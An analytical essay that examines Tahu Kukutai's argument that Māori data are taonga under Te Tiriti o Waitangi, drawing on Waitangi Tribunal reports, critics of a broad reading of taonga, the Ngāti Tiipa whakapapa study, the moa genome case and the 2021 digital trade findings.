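# Tahu Kukutai's argument that Māori data are taonga under Te Tiriti o Waitangi

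## What Te Tiriti promises about taonga

Tahu Kukutai, a New Zealand demographer, argues that data from and about Māori, the country's Indigenous people, are taonga, or treasures. Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Māori text of the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, guarantees Māori authority over their taonga. It follows that Māori should have authority over those data.

Kukutai is a professor at the University of Waikato who works on Māori and Indigenous population statistics. According to Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga's *Professor Tahu Kukutai FRSNZ*, Kukutai is a founding member of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, and a technician (roughly, an expert adviser) for the data group of the National Iwi Chairs Forum, a forum of iwi (tribal) leaders. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *2025 Te Rangi Hiroa Medal* (2025) credits Kukutai with co-editing the first scholarly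 work to develop the idea of Indigenous data sovereignty.

In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, Kukutai (2024) writes that people increasingly see data as "a modern taonga", and names the network and the iwi leaders' forum as holding that view. Kukutai works with both, which has some bearing on the argument. The premise about the treaty is older than either body and has a separate history. Kukutai writes that the treaty upholds Māori authority over "treasures of tangible and intangible value", and the dispute is mostly about the word "intangible".

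### The two texts of article 2

William Hobson, the naval captain sent out as governor, brought an English draft of the treaty to the missionary Henry Williams at about four in the afternoon of 4 February 1840, and Williams and his son Edward translated it into Māori overnight. The chiefs heard it read the next day. Another missionary, Richard Taylor, stayed up copying the Māori version onto parchment, which chiefs at Waitangi signed on 6 February. In *Submission for the Waitangi Tribunal*, the anthropologist Anne Salmond reconstructs this sequence from the surviving records. She notes that Williams was not known as one of the mission's better translators, and that only his own short English summary survives of the clause-by-clause explanations he gave the chiefs in Māori.

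In the Māori text of article 2, the Queen agrees to "te tino rangatiratanga" (the full chiefly authority) of the chiefs, the hapū (sub-tribes) and all the people over "o ratou wenua o ratou kainga me o ratou taonga katoa". Salmond and Merimeri Penfold, who tried to capture what northern chiefs would probably have understood in 1840, translate the last phrase as "their lands, their dwelling-places and all of their treasures". The English text, called "the Treaty" from here on, instead guarantees "full, exclusive and undisturbed possession" of "lands and estates, forests, fisheries and other properties".

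A lawyer who reads only the English text will tend to take "other properties" to mean more things of the kind already listed, which would exclude a language or a genealogy. In the Māori text, only land and homes come before "taonga katoa" (all taonga), so there is less to narrow its meaning.

The Māori and English texts also promise different kinds of right, rangatiratanga in one and possession in the other. The missionaries had used rangatiratanga for "kingdom" in the Lord's Prayer, and it stood for "independence" in the declaration that northern chiefs signed in 1835. Salmond concludes that Williams must have known the chiefs would understand it as something very close to sovereignty. In article 1 the chiefs gave the Queen kawanatanga, or governorship, a word they knew from Pontius Pilate and the governors of New South Wales. The gap between authority and possession is wide for intangible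 things. Someone who copies a recording leaves the first holder in undisturbed possession of it, but the holder loses any say over what happens to the copy.

### The Waitangi Tribunal and the force of its findings

Most of the official interpretation of taonga comes from the Waitangi Tribunal, which a Labour government set up in 1975. Te Tai's *Parliament and the Waitangi Tribunal* describes it as a permanent commission of inquiry that can make recommendations to the government. Any Māori may bring a claim, but the claimant must show that a law, policy, act or omission of the Crown (the New Zealand state, as the treaty partner of Māori) is inconsistent with the principles of the treaty and causes prejudice. The statute requires the Tribunal to consider both texts of the treaty and decide the issues raised by their differences. The Tribunal has exclusive authority to determine what the texts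 mean for the purposes of its own inquiries.

Outside those inquiries, the Waitangi Tribunal's findings mostly do not bind anyone. Parliament gave it the power only to recommend, with narrow exceptions for certain land, and ministers and judges can decide otherwise. In 1980 the Court of Appeal refused to let a defendant named Mihaka address a court in Māori, and held that the treaty did not deal with the point. In its report on te reo Māori, the Māori language, the Waitangi Tribunal (1986) accepted that this was the law but found that the law conflicted with the treaty. A finding that something is a taonga is likewise an official reading of what the Crown promised, and it changes nobody's legal rights until Parliament, a court or a minister acts on it.

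### The language as a taonga

Huirangi Waikerepuru and a Wellington language society, Ngā Kaiwhakapūmau i te Reo, brought the language claim. The Tribunal heard it over four weeks in 1985, its longest hearing up to then. Hirini Moko Mead, a professor at Victoria University of Wellington, testified that the taonga phrase in article 2 covers both tangible and intangible things, and translated it as "all their valued customs and possessions".

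In an earlier claim about the Kaituna River, the Tribunal had already taken the phrase to mean "all things highly prized", and in one about the Manukau Harbour it had held that taonga means more than objects of tangible value. Together, these findings amount to its general definition of taonga as anything Māori value highly, whether or not it has a physical form.

Under that definition, the language easily qualified as a taonga. The Tribunal called it an essential part of the culture and "a valued possession", and cited as evidence the speakers from every major tribe and district who had come to support the claim. If the test is value to Māori, their testimony is the right evidence, though it looks a little circular to call the language a taonga because Māori said it was. But the test has no obvious upper limit, which later caused problems for the Tribunal.

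The same report sets out what the Crown owes to a taonga. The New Zealand section of the International Commission of Jurists had pointed to the word "guarantee" in the English text. The jurists argued that "benign neglect" might have been enough if the Crown had only promised to *permit* Māori to enjoy their taonga, but that a guarantor has to act when the thing guaranteed is being lost. The Tribunal agreed, and quoted its own Manukau finding that the treaty obliges the Crown "actively to protect" Māori interests. This duty of active protection gets much of its force from an English word, although the breadth of the promise comes from the Māori text.

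Richard Benton, an education researcher who gave evidence, illustrated the duty with the example of the kākāpō, a rare parrot. Nobody would believe that the Wildlife Service was protecting the kākāpō, he argued, if it sent a few live birds to zoos and a few stuffed ones to museums, then declared an open season. Later claimants have tied the duty to Māori authority as well as the survival of taonga. In a compilation of treaty principles for claims in the Taihape district, Mōkai Pātea Claims (2020) say the duty requires honourable conduct and fair processes, among other things, and that the Crown cannot meet it through conduct that undermines tino rangatiratanga.

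The Tribunal did not read active protection as requiring everything the claimants sought. They had asked for more than seventy recommendations, including bilingual heads for every government department within ten years. The Tribunal recommended official status for the language, a right to use it in the courts and with public bodies, Māori instruction for children whose parents wanted it, and a language commission. It declined to recommend making Māori a compulsory school subject or publishing every official document in both languages.

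In 1987 Parliament passed the Māori Language Act, which set up the commission (Waitangi Treaty Grounds, *Protecting our taonga*, 2023). Kukutai relies on this history when writing that the language "is legally recognized as a taonga". It is the argument's best precedent, because the language is intangible and went from Tribunal finding to statute in about a year. Even for the language, though, the matter is not settled. After a Tribunal finding on the government's language policies in November 2025, Te Ao Māori News' *Ngāi Te Rangi welcomes Waitangi Tribunal finding on government's te reo policies* (2025) quoted Judge Williams reading from the 1986 report: "To recognise Māori officially is one thing, to enable its use widely is another".

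### Radio waves, which neither party knew of

Unlike the Māori language, radio broadcasting did not exist when Te Tiriti was signed in 1840. The government's plan to sell radio frequencies, after it passed the Radiocommunications Act in 1989, therefore raised the question of whether article 2 could cover something unknown to both sides when they signed. Although the government had agreed to reserve more than thirty frequencies for Māori language and culture, Ngā Kaiwhakapūmau went back to the Waitangi Tribunal. The Tribunal recommended delaying the sale by six months so that the government could find out more about what Māori needed, according to its newsletter, *Te Manutukutuku Issue 7* (1990).

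The Tribunal's reasoning in that 1990 report went further than its recommendation. According to the Māori Law Review's *March 1999 Contents* (1999), the Tribunal treated the spectrum as a taonga, but an "in-between" one, because neither treaty party knew of it in 1840. It found that Māori were entitled to access as of right, beyond the general public's access, only partly because radio is so closely tied to language. It ranked management in the wider public interest first, then the Māori interest, then commercial and recreational interests. The finding therefore supports the argument that a taonga can be newer than the treaty, but gives less support to the claim that taonga status carries exclusive control.

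In 1999 the Crown proposed to auction 35 more management rights, each for twenty years, and this time the Tribunal split. The majority, J. M. Anderson and M. P. K. Sorrenson, held that the treaty is a living document that must meet changing circumstances. They pointed out that claims to resources the treaty does not name were not new. The government had negotiated the opening of the goldfields with Māori and paid them licence fees, and Māori had protested when the Petroleum Act of 1937 made oil Crown property.

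Judge P. J. Savage of the Tribunal dissented, making a careful case against a wide definition of taonga. Scoop's *A ray of sunshine in the radio spectrum debate* reprints the central passage. A Māori academic had testified that a taonga is anything iwi value highly. When pressed, the witness accepted that article 2 must mean things of spiritual or cultural significance, but added that for Māori everything has a spiritual or cultural dimension. Savage replied that this view brings the word perilously close to meaning "anything you like", which would make the promise too indefinite to be a promise. Savage relied instead on the word "their". Article 2 reserves to Māori "ratou taonga", *their* taonga, which Savage read as excluding the taonga of mankind at large. This reading does not rule out intangible taonga, but it requires a prior connection between the thing and the people claiming it.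 Data about Māori people might meet that condition rather well, though the radio spectrum meets it badly.

Ministers sided with the dissent. Sir Douglas Graham, the minister for treaty negotiations, told Parliament that the issue was whether the spectrum was "a valid taonga in 1840", as Laxon and Perry reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. Whatarangi Winiata, a Māori professor, answered that the spectrum had existed before 1840 and that only the technology for using it was new. The auction went ahead. In 2013 the government announced that spectrum is not a taonga. Turia (2013), in *Accept beads and blankets again No, prime minister*, attacked the decision as a complete disregard for the Tribunal. A later agreement between the Crown and Māori records the view that spectrum is a taonga, but as the opinion of the Māori working group that negotiated the agreement.

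### Did the word mean physical goods in 1840?

Some critics reject all the findings from the language claim onwards. The lawyer Gary Judd (2024), in *Taonga*, examines the first dictionaries. The missionary Thomas Kendall and the Cambridge linguist Samuel Lee worked on a vocabulary while the chiefs Hongi Hika and Waikato were in England. Published in 1820, it defines taonga as "Property procured by the spear, &c." William Williams, whose brother Henry translated the treaty, prepared a dictionary in 1838 that defines it as "Property", and the 1852 edition has "Property; treasure". Every example sentence that Judd found uses the word for tangible belongings. Judd concludes that article 2 promised land, homes and other ordinary property.

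Other writers have added evidence about what taonga meant. In *Treaty myth persists*, Hampton (2012) cites F. E. Maning, a settler who arrived in 1833 and translated taonga as "Goods; property". Hampton also cites the Māori statesman Sir Āpirana Ngata, who illustrated the word in his 1922 explanation of the treaty with a canoe, a weapon, a sweet potato pit and a cultivation. Seed (2024) examined thousands of uses of the word in newspapers between 1842 and 1900, and claims to prove beyond doubt that in 1840 it meant something "physical, alienable, portable".

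This evidence shows that people commonly used taonga for goods, and few sources are closer in time to the signing than the dictionaries. It is weaker evidence that people would not have applied the word to anything else, because a one-word gloss for learners was not meant to define the limits of a concept, and missionaries and newspapers often had reason to write about goods.

In 1986 the Tribunal based its answer on what the chiefs would have expected, not on Māori dictionaries. It thought few of them would have signed if Hobson had told them that the guarantee excluded the right to use their own language in public proceedings. It also borrowed a rule from a 1981 case about an 1818 treaty, in which the Ontario Court of Appeal held that courts should read ambiguous wording against the side that drafted it. Seed calls the use of this rule a scam that makes the English text disappear. That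 is hard to reconcile with the 1986 report, which relies on the English word "guarantee" for the duty of active protection. But the Tribunal's point about expectations is a judgement about what people would have done, and in its reasoning on article 2 it cited no use of taonga from before 1840 for something intangible. The critics have stronger documentary evidence on the narrow question of what the word meant in 1840.

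In 1999 the Tribunal found that the people of the Whanganui River regarded the river as a taonga, an ancestral treasure and a living being, and therefore not as a commodity to be traded. The Māori Law Review's *June 1999 Contents* (1999) reports that the Tribunal also held that rangatiratanga adds political autonomy to the rights of an owner. If the Tribunal is right, being alienable is not what makes a thing a taonga.

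A further question is how much weight the 1840 meaning should carry. Even Savage, whose spectrum dissent critics might have expected to support them on this point, wrote that the treaty and its principles cannot be locked into any particular time. Crown departments have not kept to the older meaning either. In August 2024 the foreign ministry published its *Māori Data Governance Strategy*, which quotes the taonga phrase from article 2 and adds in brackets, without argument, that taonga include data.

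## Why Kukutai counts Māori data as taonga

In its shortest form, Kukutai's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Te Tiriti upholds Māori authority over their taonga.
2. Māori data are taonga.
3. So Māori hold authority over Māori data, and the Crown must protect those data.

The part of the argument about the Crown also relies on the duty of active protection. Kukutai treats premise 1 as settled and spends little time on what "taonga" meant in 1840. Premise 2 is newer, and Kukutai has worded it differently over the years.

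Kukutai, Cassim and colleagues (2023), in *Māori Data Sovereignty and Privacy*, come closest to giving all three steps in one place. Starting from article 2, they argue that taonga status indicates how strong the Māori interest in a thing is, and therefore how much active protection the Crown owes. They think the Crown's responsibilities for Māori data include influencing the conditions under which private companies collect, store, use and share them. But on premise 2, they say only that Māori data are "often described as a taonga", and cite two Māori data organisations that describe them that way.

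Earlier texts rely on the premise even less. In *Data sovereignty for indigenous peoples*, the opening chapter of a book they edited in 2016, Kukutai and Taylor report that Te Mana Raraunga calls data a living taonga in its charter. But they base their own conclusion, that authority over information should move from states to Indigenous peoples, on the UN declaration on Indigenous rights. A year later, in *Indigenous and Māori Data Sovereignty*, a set of slides for policy agencies, Kukutai, Hudson and Cormack (2017) still listed "How are data a taonga" among the topics to be studied.

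Kukutai and Cormack (2019), in *Mana motuhake ā-raraunga*, then argued for Māori control of Māori data without using the word taonga. Their main example was the 2018 census, in which the national statistics office, Stats NZ, filled gaps with other government records. Those records supplied 23% of the people counted as Māori. They objected that the groups most affected had no meaningful say in such decisions, and appealed to inherent rights and the UN declaration. So Kukutai has a case for Māori authority over data that doesn't depend on premise 2.

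An April 2024 piece says data "are seen as" a modern taonga and links to a law journal article by Katharina Ruckstuhl instead of arguing the point. Two years later, Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai (2026) write in *If It Don't Talk, It's Not Whakapapa Data* that Indigenous data "is a taonga (treasure)". They cite the 2023 paper, which was more careful and noted that the Tribunal did not call all data taonga. The claim became firmer between 2023 and 2026 without a stronger argument for it. Perhaps Kukutai now regards the point as obvious, and it is natural to be brief in the introduction to an article about something else.

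### What counts as Māori data

Te Mana Raraunga's charter defines Māori data as data that Māori produce, or that are about Māori and the environments they have relationships with. In *Māori Data Sovereignty*, a talk to a data summit, Kukutai (2018) added "regardless of who controls it" and gave examples. An iwi's business records are data from Māori. The Integrated Data Infrastructure, a Stats NZ research database that links people's records across government, holds data about Māori that others generated. Information on Māori land is data about Māori resources.

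Later definitions are wider. The 2023 paper covers data that are *for* Māori and mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge) in all its forms, including prayers, ancient chants and traditional stories. Kukutai and colleagues report that Te Kāhui Raraunga, the trust that does data work for the iwi leaders' forum, includes any data that Māori have a connection to. The UN special rapporteur on privacy, who has endorsed Indigenous data sovereignty, also includes data that may affect Indigenous peoples.

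Premise 2 is much easier to accept for some kinds of Māori data than for others. An ancient chant is still treasured after somebody digitises it. But nearly every national dataset includes data about Māori, because Māori are about 17% of the population. The category of data that may *affect* Māori has almost no limit, since it would include a bank's credit model or an interest rate forecast. Such data may also lack the prior connection to a people that Judge Savage required in the spectrum case.

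### All Māori data, or some?

People mean different things when they call Māori data taonga. Some mean that all Māori data are taonga, as the 2026 sentence implies. Others mean that any data could become taonga if Māori find a use for them. A more modest claim is that only some Māori data are taonga, depending on the context.

Hudson's (2018) slides for a data ethics course at Wellington School of Medicine, *Māori Data Sovereignty*, collect other people's tests for deciding whether something is a taonga, none of them Kukutai's. In a 2016 memorandum for Auckland's Independent Māori Statutory Board, the law firm Kāhui Legal drew on the Tribunal's reports for a test based on value and significance to Māori. The firm expected that whether data met the test would depend on context. It suggested that Māori data held by the Crown could sit on a spectrum, with Crown obligations and Māori rights varying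 along it.

Dewes interviewed Māori informants in 2017 and identified three factors for judging whether data are taonga: provenance (whether the dataset comes from a significant source), opportunity (whether it can support Māori aspirations for their people or land) and utility (whether it has more than one use). Provenance is close to what makes a carving or a genealogy treasured. The other two factors are looser, and a well-kept address file would probably meet both.

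Will Edwards, of the Ngāruahine iwi and the iwi leaders' data group, puts even more weight on usefulness: "All data is potential taonga in relation to its utility". On this view, a new technology can turn a neglected file into a taonga. This is plausible because people often find value in records that nobody had in mind when collecting them. But Article 2 guarantees authority over taonga, and it is unclear what the Crown owes Māori when data are only potential taonga.

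Kukutai and Taylor summarise a chapter on the Whakatōhea iwi in which Hudson, Dickie Farrar and Lesley McLean suggested that only culturally sensitive data might be sovereign for iwi, with flexible ownership of the rest. This is much narrower than the broad claim. The 2023 paper is also closer to a claim about some data than about all data. It says that "some kinds of data" will probably need more specific protection because of their sensitivity, their value or the contexts in which they are used.

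### The Ngāti Tiipa study

Kukutai's own work with one hapū offers the best evidence on which Māori data might count as taonga. It concerns whakapapa, which means genealogy in a wide sense, the ties that link people, ancestors, places and the spiritual realm. Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai assume that whakapapa information is a taonga of the highest sensitivity, and they ask which digital data count as whakapapa data.

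Ngāti Tiipa is one of 33 hapū and iwi in the Waikato-Tainui confederation, and its land lies along the lower Waikato River. In November and December 2024, Tarapa-Dewes, a descendant of the hapū, led two wānanga (gatherings for sharing and testing knowledge) at its main marae (communal meeting place). The 23 participants included elders in their sixties to eighties and younger people aged 18 to 35. The marae committee and the participants gave consent.

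At the first gathering, participants worked through a coroner's inquiry from the national archives that mentioned their relatives. Tarapa-Dewes transcribed the discussion, coded it and drafted three themes, with advice from Kukutai and people of the marae. At the second gathering, participants checked the themes and applied them to five more scenarios:

- Māori Land Court records from the 1800s
- registration as a member of Waikato-Tainui
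- the entries for Ngāti Tiipa's marae on the Māori Maps website
- a commercial genealogy company's offer of DNA tests
- a supermarket trial of face recognition.

They arrived at three kinds of whakapapa data. The first connects people with their living and dead relatives. The second connects people with places and the natural world, including the Waikato River, which participants described as an ancestor. The third connects people with the spiritual realm. For example, in the discussion of the marae entries, an elder's explanations led younger participants to link what was on the screen to the creation sequence and to the ancestors' voyage from Hawaiki, the Polynesian homeland.

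The coroner's file shows how an ordinary record, which a stranger would read as names and ages, can become whakapapa data. Participants worked out from the surnames and ages that some of the people in the file were siblings. A younger participant then asked whether one of them was the sister of an elder in the room. She was, and the file also concerned the elder's father and four of her siblings. Two of the elder's nieces were also in the room.

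Birth certificates are the study's simplest case. Participants called them inherently whakapapa data because they record who descends from whom. The certificates would count as taonga under any of the three claims about Māori data, even though the state creates them and uses the same form for everybody.

The land court records also list generations, which the authors count as whakapapa regardless of format. But reading the records led the elders to recall marae, settlements and families that the court had never written down, so some of what the participants valued was knowledge that the records brought back. In such a case, access can be as important as control. Kukutai and colleagues recount that in 2008 New Zealand's Law Commission, a government law reform body, observed that putting Māori land records online let people retrace their whakapapa and their rights in land. It also made it harder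 for the group to act as kaitiaki, the guardians who decide how others may treat a taonga.

The supermarket case is harder. Face recognition software turns a photograph into a template of measurements and looks for matches. Some women of Ngāti Tiipa wear moko kauae, the chin tattoo, and one elder said that hers "really belongs to whānau", the extended family. She got it after the last of her parents' generation died, to represent that generation. Another participant said that without a story "it's just a tattoo" and "it's not talking". The participants agreed that digital images of moko kauae are whakapapa data because of the stories that go with them.

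By that standard a face template seems to fall outside the category, since it keeps the geometry without the story. Yet Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai object to the loss of the story. Their objection makes more sense if an image's status depends on what the family can connect to it, regardless of what the supermarket knows or stores. In that case the supermarket cannot tell from its own files which images are taonga, so it would have to ask or treat all of them with care.

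### Does "relational" strengthen the claim or narrow it?

The authors conclude that it is more useful to think of whakapapa data as dynamic and relational than as having "a fixed, inherent attribute". They depart from this view when they call some data inherently whakapapa, including digital representations of rivers and mountains. That is a sizeable group, and a tourist's photograph of the Waikato River would seem to belong in it.

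The relational finding does not support the claim that all Māori data are taonga. If a record becomes whakapapa data when people can tie it to their relatives, places or ancestors, then some records about Māori are not whakapapa data, or not yet. They might be taonga for another reason, but the study gives none. Te Mana Raraunga's principle that "All data has a whakapapa" does not support the claim either. It calls for accurate information on where data came from and why someone collected them, and every dataset has an origin of that kind, including one on steel prices.

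The finding does support the idea that data are *potentially* taonga, and it explains that potential more specifically than usefulness does. Linking datasets can reveal family ties that none of them showed alone, so a file that is harmless now may later amount to a family tree. An agency therefore cannot classify its records only once. The study supports calling fewer data taonga today, but it also implies that holders should discuss a wider range of data with Māori.

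Twenty-three people from one hapū are a narrow basis for this conclusion. The themes were also first developed from a single scenario, and the participants who later applied them to the other five scenarios had helped to create them. The study's strength is that its participants had the most direct claim to know. But it did not cover whether census tables or hospital statistics are taonga, and the broadest form of premise 2 depends on that.

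### The moa genome

Moa were large flightless birds that died out soon after Polynesians settled New Zealand in the late 13th century. In *A nuclear genome assembly of an extinct flightless bird*, Edwards, Cloutier and colleagues (2024) sequenced DNA from the bone of a little bush moa. They recovered almost 900 million base pairs, about three quarters the length of the emu genome they used as a guide. They also estimated how many moa had lived and identified genes for smell and ultraviolet vision. The bone came from a cave somewhere in the South Island and had been in a Toronto museum since the late 1990s.

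Kukutai and Black (2024), in *CARE-ing for Indigenous nonhuman genomic data*, use the paper as an example of good intentions falling short. The scientists put the sequence in the Aotearoa Genomic Data Repository, where kaitiaki decide who may use data from culturally important species. But the sequence was also in GenBank, an American database open to anyone. Kukutai and Black conclude that Indigenous control is "often illusory". In this case there may have been little left to control, because a draft of the genome had appeared in 2019, according to a Massey University biologist quoted in Scimex's *Little bush moa genome shines a light on NZ's extinct native birds* (2024).

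Kukutai and Black treat the moa sequence as Māori data because, they write, moa are kin to Māori, as the buffalo is to the Lakota. They call moa "ancestral treasures", but they appeal to international agreements on biodiversity and do not mention Te Tiriti.

To apply premise 2 to the moa, one has to show that data from a treasured bird are also treasured. New Zealand geneticists have made this connection for other species in two ways. *Demographic History and Genetic Diversity of Rātā Moehau*, on a critically endangered tree, describes the tree as a taonga of the Ngāti Kuri iwi and its genomic data as "taonga in their own right". *The Complete Chromosome‐Level Genome and Mitogenome Assembly of Seriola lalandi lalandi*, on the yellowtail kingfish, says that because the fish came from the region of the Patuharakeke people, their guardianship covers the species, the individual fish and the data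 from it. The second way is easier to defend because it needs no separate proof that anyone treasures a genetic sequence. However, it requires knowing where the specimen came from, and the moa bone's origin was barely known.

Edwards and colleagues compared the bone's DNA with samples from other moa and found that it matched birds from Tākaka and Punakaiki, in the north of the South Island. They hoped this would help to identify "the appropriate cultural context". The match suggested which Māori to ask, but only after the researchers had done the analysis that some might want Māori to authorise.

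Even when it is clear whom to ask, Māori may still disagree. In 2025 the South Island iwi Ngāi Tahu was working with the filmmaker Peter Jackson on a project to bring back the moa using DNA from preserved bones. Other Māori researchers, including Black, warned against turning taonga into spectacle, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Māori researchers share concerns on the revival of the moa* (2025). Both sides can accept that moa are taonga. Under Premise 2, Māori should decide, but the premise does not specify which Māori or what they should decide.

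### A category wide enough for everything

If all Māori data are taonga, the word covers both sacred genealogies and parking fines, and it seems to protect nothing in particular. This is Savage's complaint about "anything you like" applied to data, and it has some force against the broad claim.

A broad category can still be useful, though. New Zealand's Privacy Act covers any information about an identifiable individual, including the parking fine. To the extent that the Act works, it does so because it has thirteen principles on what an agency must do with that information.

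Hudson offers something similar for Māori data. An organisation first checks whether a dataset contains Māori data, then decides with iwi or other Māori treaty partners whether it is a taonga. If it is, they rate it on ten questions, such as how sensitive and how unusual the data are and whether the user has an existing relationship with them. A high rating calls for Māori control or partnership. For a middling rating, consulting Māori or telling them about the use may be enough. Data with a low rating can be open to everyone. In Scoop's *Researchers Make The Case For Extending Indigenous Data Sovereignty In Science*, Black says that Māori data sovereignty "doesn't mean data gets locked away".

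A strong claim that data are taonga can also be outweighed by a stronger claim. When a Māori health organisation went to court in 2021 for the vaccination records of Māori it wanted to reach, Lady Tureiti Moxon gave evidence that if there is taonga in data, "that taonga must give way to life and health". Kukutai and colleagues quote her to warn against protecting data at the expense of the people the data describe.

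Grading answers the objection but changes the argument. In the numbered version, taonga status brings Māori authority, which article 2 promises over *all* taonga. On Kāhui Legal's sliding scale, the strength of the Māori right varies, and at the bottom the Crown may owe very little. Te Mana Raraunga's principles avoid that result by keeping Māori authority constant. Māori decide which data are tapu (restricted) and which are noa (open). This is more faithful to the text of article 2, but someone must make that decision for an enormous number of datasets, most of which no iwi has seen.

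In recent work, Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai suggest whakapapa as a more manageable place to start. They call it a "strategic response" to focus on "what is most precious". Premise 2 is persuasive for birth records, DNA and genealogies, because Māori treated this information as a taonga long before anyone stored it on a computer. For a table of traffic offences by ethnicity, Kukutai asserts the premise more than she argues for it.

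## What Wai 262, the 2021 trade report and UNDRIP support

The Waitangi Tribunal treated mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge) as a taonga in its Wai 262 report and its 2021 report on digital trade. Kukutai also bases Māori authority over data on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP). The two reports and UNDRIP better support the claim that some Māori data are taonga, or that Māori should govern them, than the claim that all Māori data are taonga.

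### The Wai 262 claim

In 1991 six claimants, each from a different iwi, lodged the Wai 262 claim about native plants and animals and the knowledge that goes with them. They argued that other people were collecting and using them while the Crown denied Māori the authority that article 2 of Te Tiriti had promised. When the Tribunal published its report, *Ko Aotearoa Tēnei*, in July 2011, only one of the six, Saana Murray of Ngāti Kurī, was still alive.

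The Tribunal defined mātauranga Māori broadly, to include language, technology, systems of law and property, and the knowledge needed to grow, store and hunt food. It also included whakapapa, which helps Kukutai's case that birth records and genealogies are taonga.

The Tribunal set out to protect the relationship between a taonga and its kaitiaki, or guardians. It proposed a fairly strict test for creative works, under which a taonga work must be entirely an expression of mātauranga Māori, invoke ancestral connections, reflect traditional stories, and have both mauri (a life force) and living kaitiaki. A carved meeting house could meet this test. A company logo with a generic Māori spiral would probably belong to a less protected class, "taonga-derived works", which look Māori but have no living kaitiaki. Under the Tribunal's proposals, people could object to offensive public use of either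 class, but only the kaitiaki of a taonga work would have a say over its commercial use.

Few datasets would pass that test. Some of the whakapapa data that Ngāti Tiipa discussed might, because they came with stories and with people responsible for them. A table of traffic offences, however, has no obvious kaitiaki.

The Crown's duties varied too. In environmental management, the Tribunal wanted kaitiaki to control some taonga, share control of others with the Crown, and have real influence over decisions about the rest. For international negotiations, it described a sliding scale. If the Māori interest was slight, officials might only have to inform Māori or ask for their views, but if it was central, they would have to negotiate with Māori over the country's position. The spectrum Kāhui Legal proposed for Māori data in 2016 follows the same pattern.

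The Tribunal also weighed Māori interests against those of artists, scientists, businesses and the public. It found that kaitiaki are entitled to reasonable protection of their relationship with native species, and that how much is reasonable depends on the case. It did not find that iwi own those species or their genes.

The resulting rights can be modest, as with the haka "Ka Mate", which the Ngāti Toa chief Te Rauparaha composed in about 1820 and the national rugby team performs before matches. In 2014 Parliament gave Ngāti Toa a right of attribution, so certain commercial users must name Te Rauparaha as the composer. The iwi cannot use that right to forbid performances or charge for them.

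### From knowledge to data

*Ko Aotearoa Tēnei* predates the data sovereignty movement. Kukutai and Taylor's book on the subject came out five years later. In July 2017, *Data for Governance Governance of Data*, a set of slides on Hudson's website, noted that the Tribunal had not specifically considered whether Māori data are taonga. Applying the Wai 262 findings to data therefore extends them.

The usual argument for extending protection to data is that mātauranga Māori consists of data, so protecting the knowledge requires protecting the data. That is reasonable for recorded chants or an iwi's map of its fishing grounds. The Tribunal came close to the subject in a chapter on mātauranga held by Crown bodies, including archives, libraries and museums.

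But if all mātauranga consists of data, it doesn't follow that all Māori data are mātauranga. For example, the ethnicity column in a hospital database is information about Māori that the hospital collects for its own purposes, and it contains very little Māori knowledge.

Ruckstuhl, whose article Kukutai cited in 2024, supports the extension with a historical comparison. Colonial powers treated Indigenous land as *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one, and Ruckstuhl argues that companies and states now treat data as *datum nullius*, free for anyone to take. The comparison explains why treating data as ownerless would worry Māori in particular, but it doesn't establish which data are taonga. For that, Ruckstuhl turns to the findings in two Tribunal cases.

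### The 2021 trade report

The Tribunal considered data in Wai 2522, its inquiry into the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which took effect for New Zealand at the end of 2018. The inquiry had begun with the agreement's predecessor. By the last stage, the Crown and the claimants had settled their disputes over secrecy and consultation through mediation, and most claimants had withdrawn. The two remaining claims were both about the electronic commerce chapter.

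The panel heard them over three days in November 2020. One panel member, Hirini Moko Mead, had testified in the language claim 35 years earlier that taonga can be intangible.

The claimants wanted the Tribunal to accept that Māori data are taonga. They argued that the chapter made it even harder for Māori to control those data and would hamper any later government that tried to protect the data. The Crown replied that such findings were premature, and that whether particular data are taonga depends on context.

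The Tribunal partly supported the general claim that Māori data are taonga. It reasoned that data can record mātauranga Māori, as a digitised genealogy does, and that mātauranga Māori also generates data. For example, an iwi might monitor a shellfish bed by traditional signs and write down the results. Rules for the digital world therefore affect mātauranga Māori, which is a taonga, even if no one has decided the status of each file. But the Tribunal said, "We are not able to say whether all data is taonga".

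The Tribunal therefore left the broad form of premise 2 open. Kukutai can fairly say that the Tribunal has not rejected it, but the Crown can just as fairly reply that no official inquiry has accepted it and that the Crown's point about context still stands.

The Tribunal's report cites an article by Kukutai and Donna Cormack, and Cormack gave evidence. This was proper, since a tribunal ought to hear from people who have studied the subject. But Kukutai and her colleagues influenced the Tribunal's view, so the report is not fully independent support when they later cite it.

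### What the Crown got wrong

The Waitangi Tribunal (2021) ruled for the claimants without finding that all data are taonga. It found that the Crown had breached the principles of partnership and active protection, and that Māori had suffered prejudice as a result.

The Tribunal faulted how the Crown had decided what to negotiate for. Officials had aimed to keep the chapter consistent with existing New Zealand policy and earlier trade agreements, a position the Tribunal called "largely reactive or passive". If domestic policy does little to protect mātauranga Māori online, an agreement that matches it leaves that protection weak and can make it harder to strengthen. The finding resembles the Tribunal's 1986 finding on the Māori language.

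Three of the chapter's rules contributed to the breach:

- **Data flows.** Governments must let businesses send information across borders, including personal information. A law that required an iwi's consent before a company sent whakapapa data overseas could conflict with this rule.
- **Local storage.** Governments may not make foreign companies use servers in the country as a condition of doing business there.
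- **Source code.** Governments may not demand the source code of mass-market software as a condition of its import or sale. That could be an obstacle for a regulator who wanted to check how a program treats Māori.

The Tribunal examined a fourth rule, against discriminating between digital products, and found no breach there.

The Crown had a serious defence. The first two rules let governments pursue a legitimate public policy objective if they restrict trade no more than necessary. The agreement also has a general exception for measures that New Zealand considers necessary to give Māori more favourable treatment, including under the Treaty of Waitangi. The chapter does not apply to information that governments hold, including the census and the Integrated Data Infrastructure.

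The Tribunal decided that relying on these exceptions and exclusions still fell short of active protection. One of its concerns was "regulatory chill", in which a government drops a good law because another country might challenge it. The Tribunal thought this risk was material but hard to measure. Nobody had shown that New Zealand had abandoned a particular protection for Māori data, which weakens the finding. Still, if the Crown's duty is to prevent harm to a taonga, it has to act before the harm is proven.

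The exclusion for government information limits how far the finding supports Kukutai's argument. Many of her examples, such as the 2018 census, concern what the state does with records it already holds, and the trade rules do not cover those decisions. The 2021 report is more relevant to private companies and to future laws that might regulate them.

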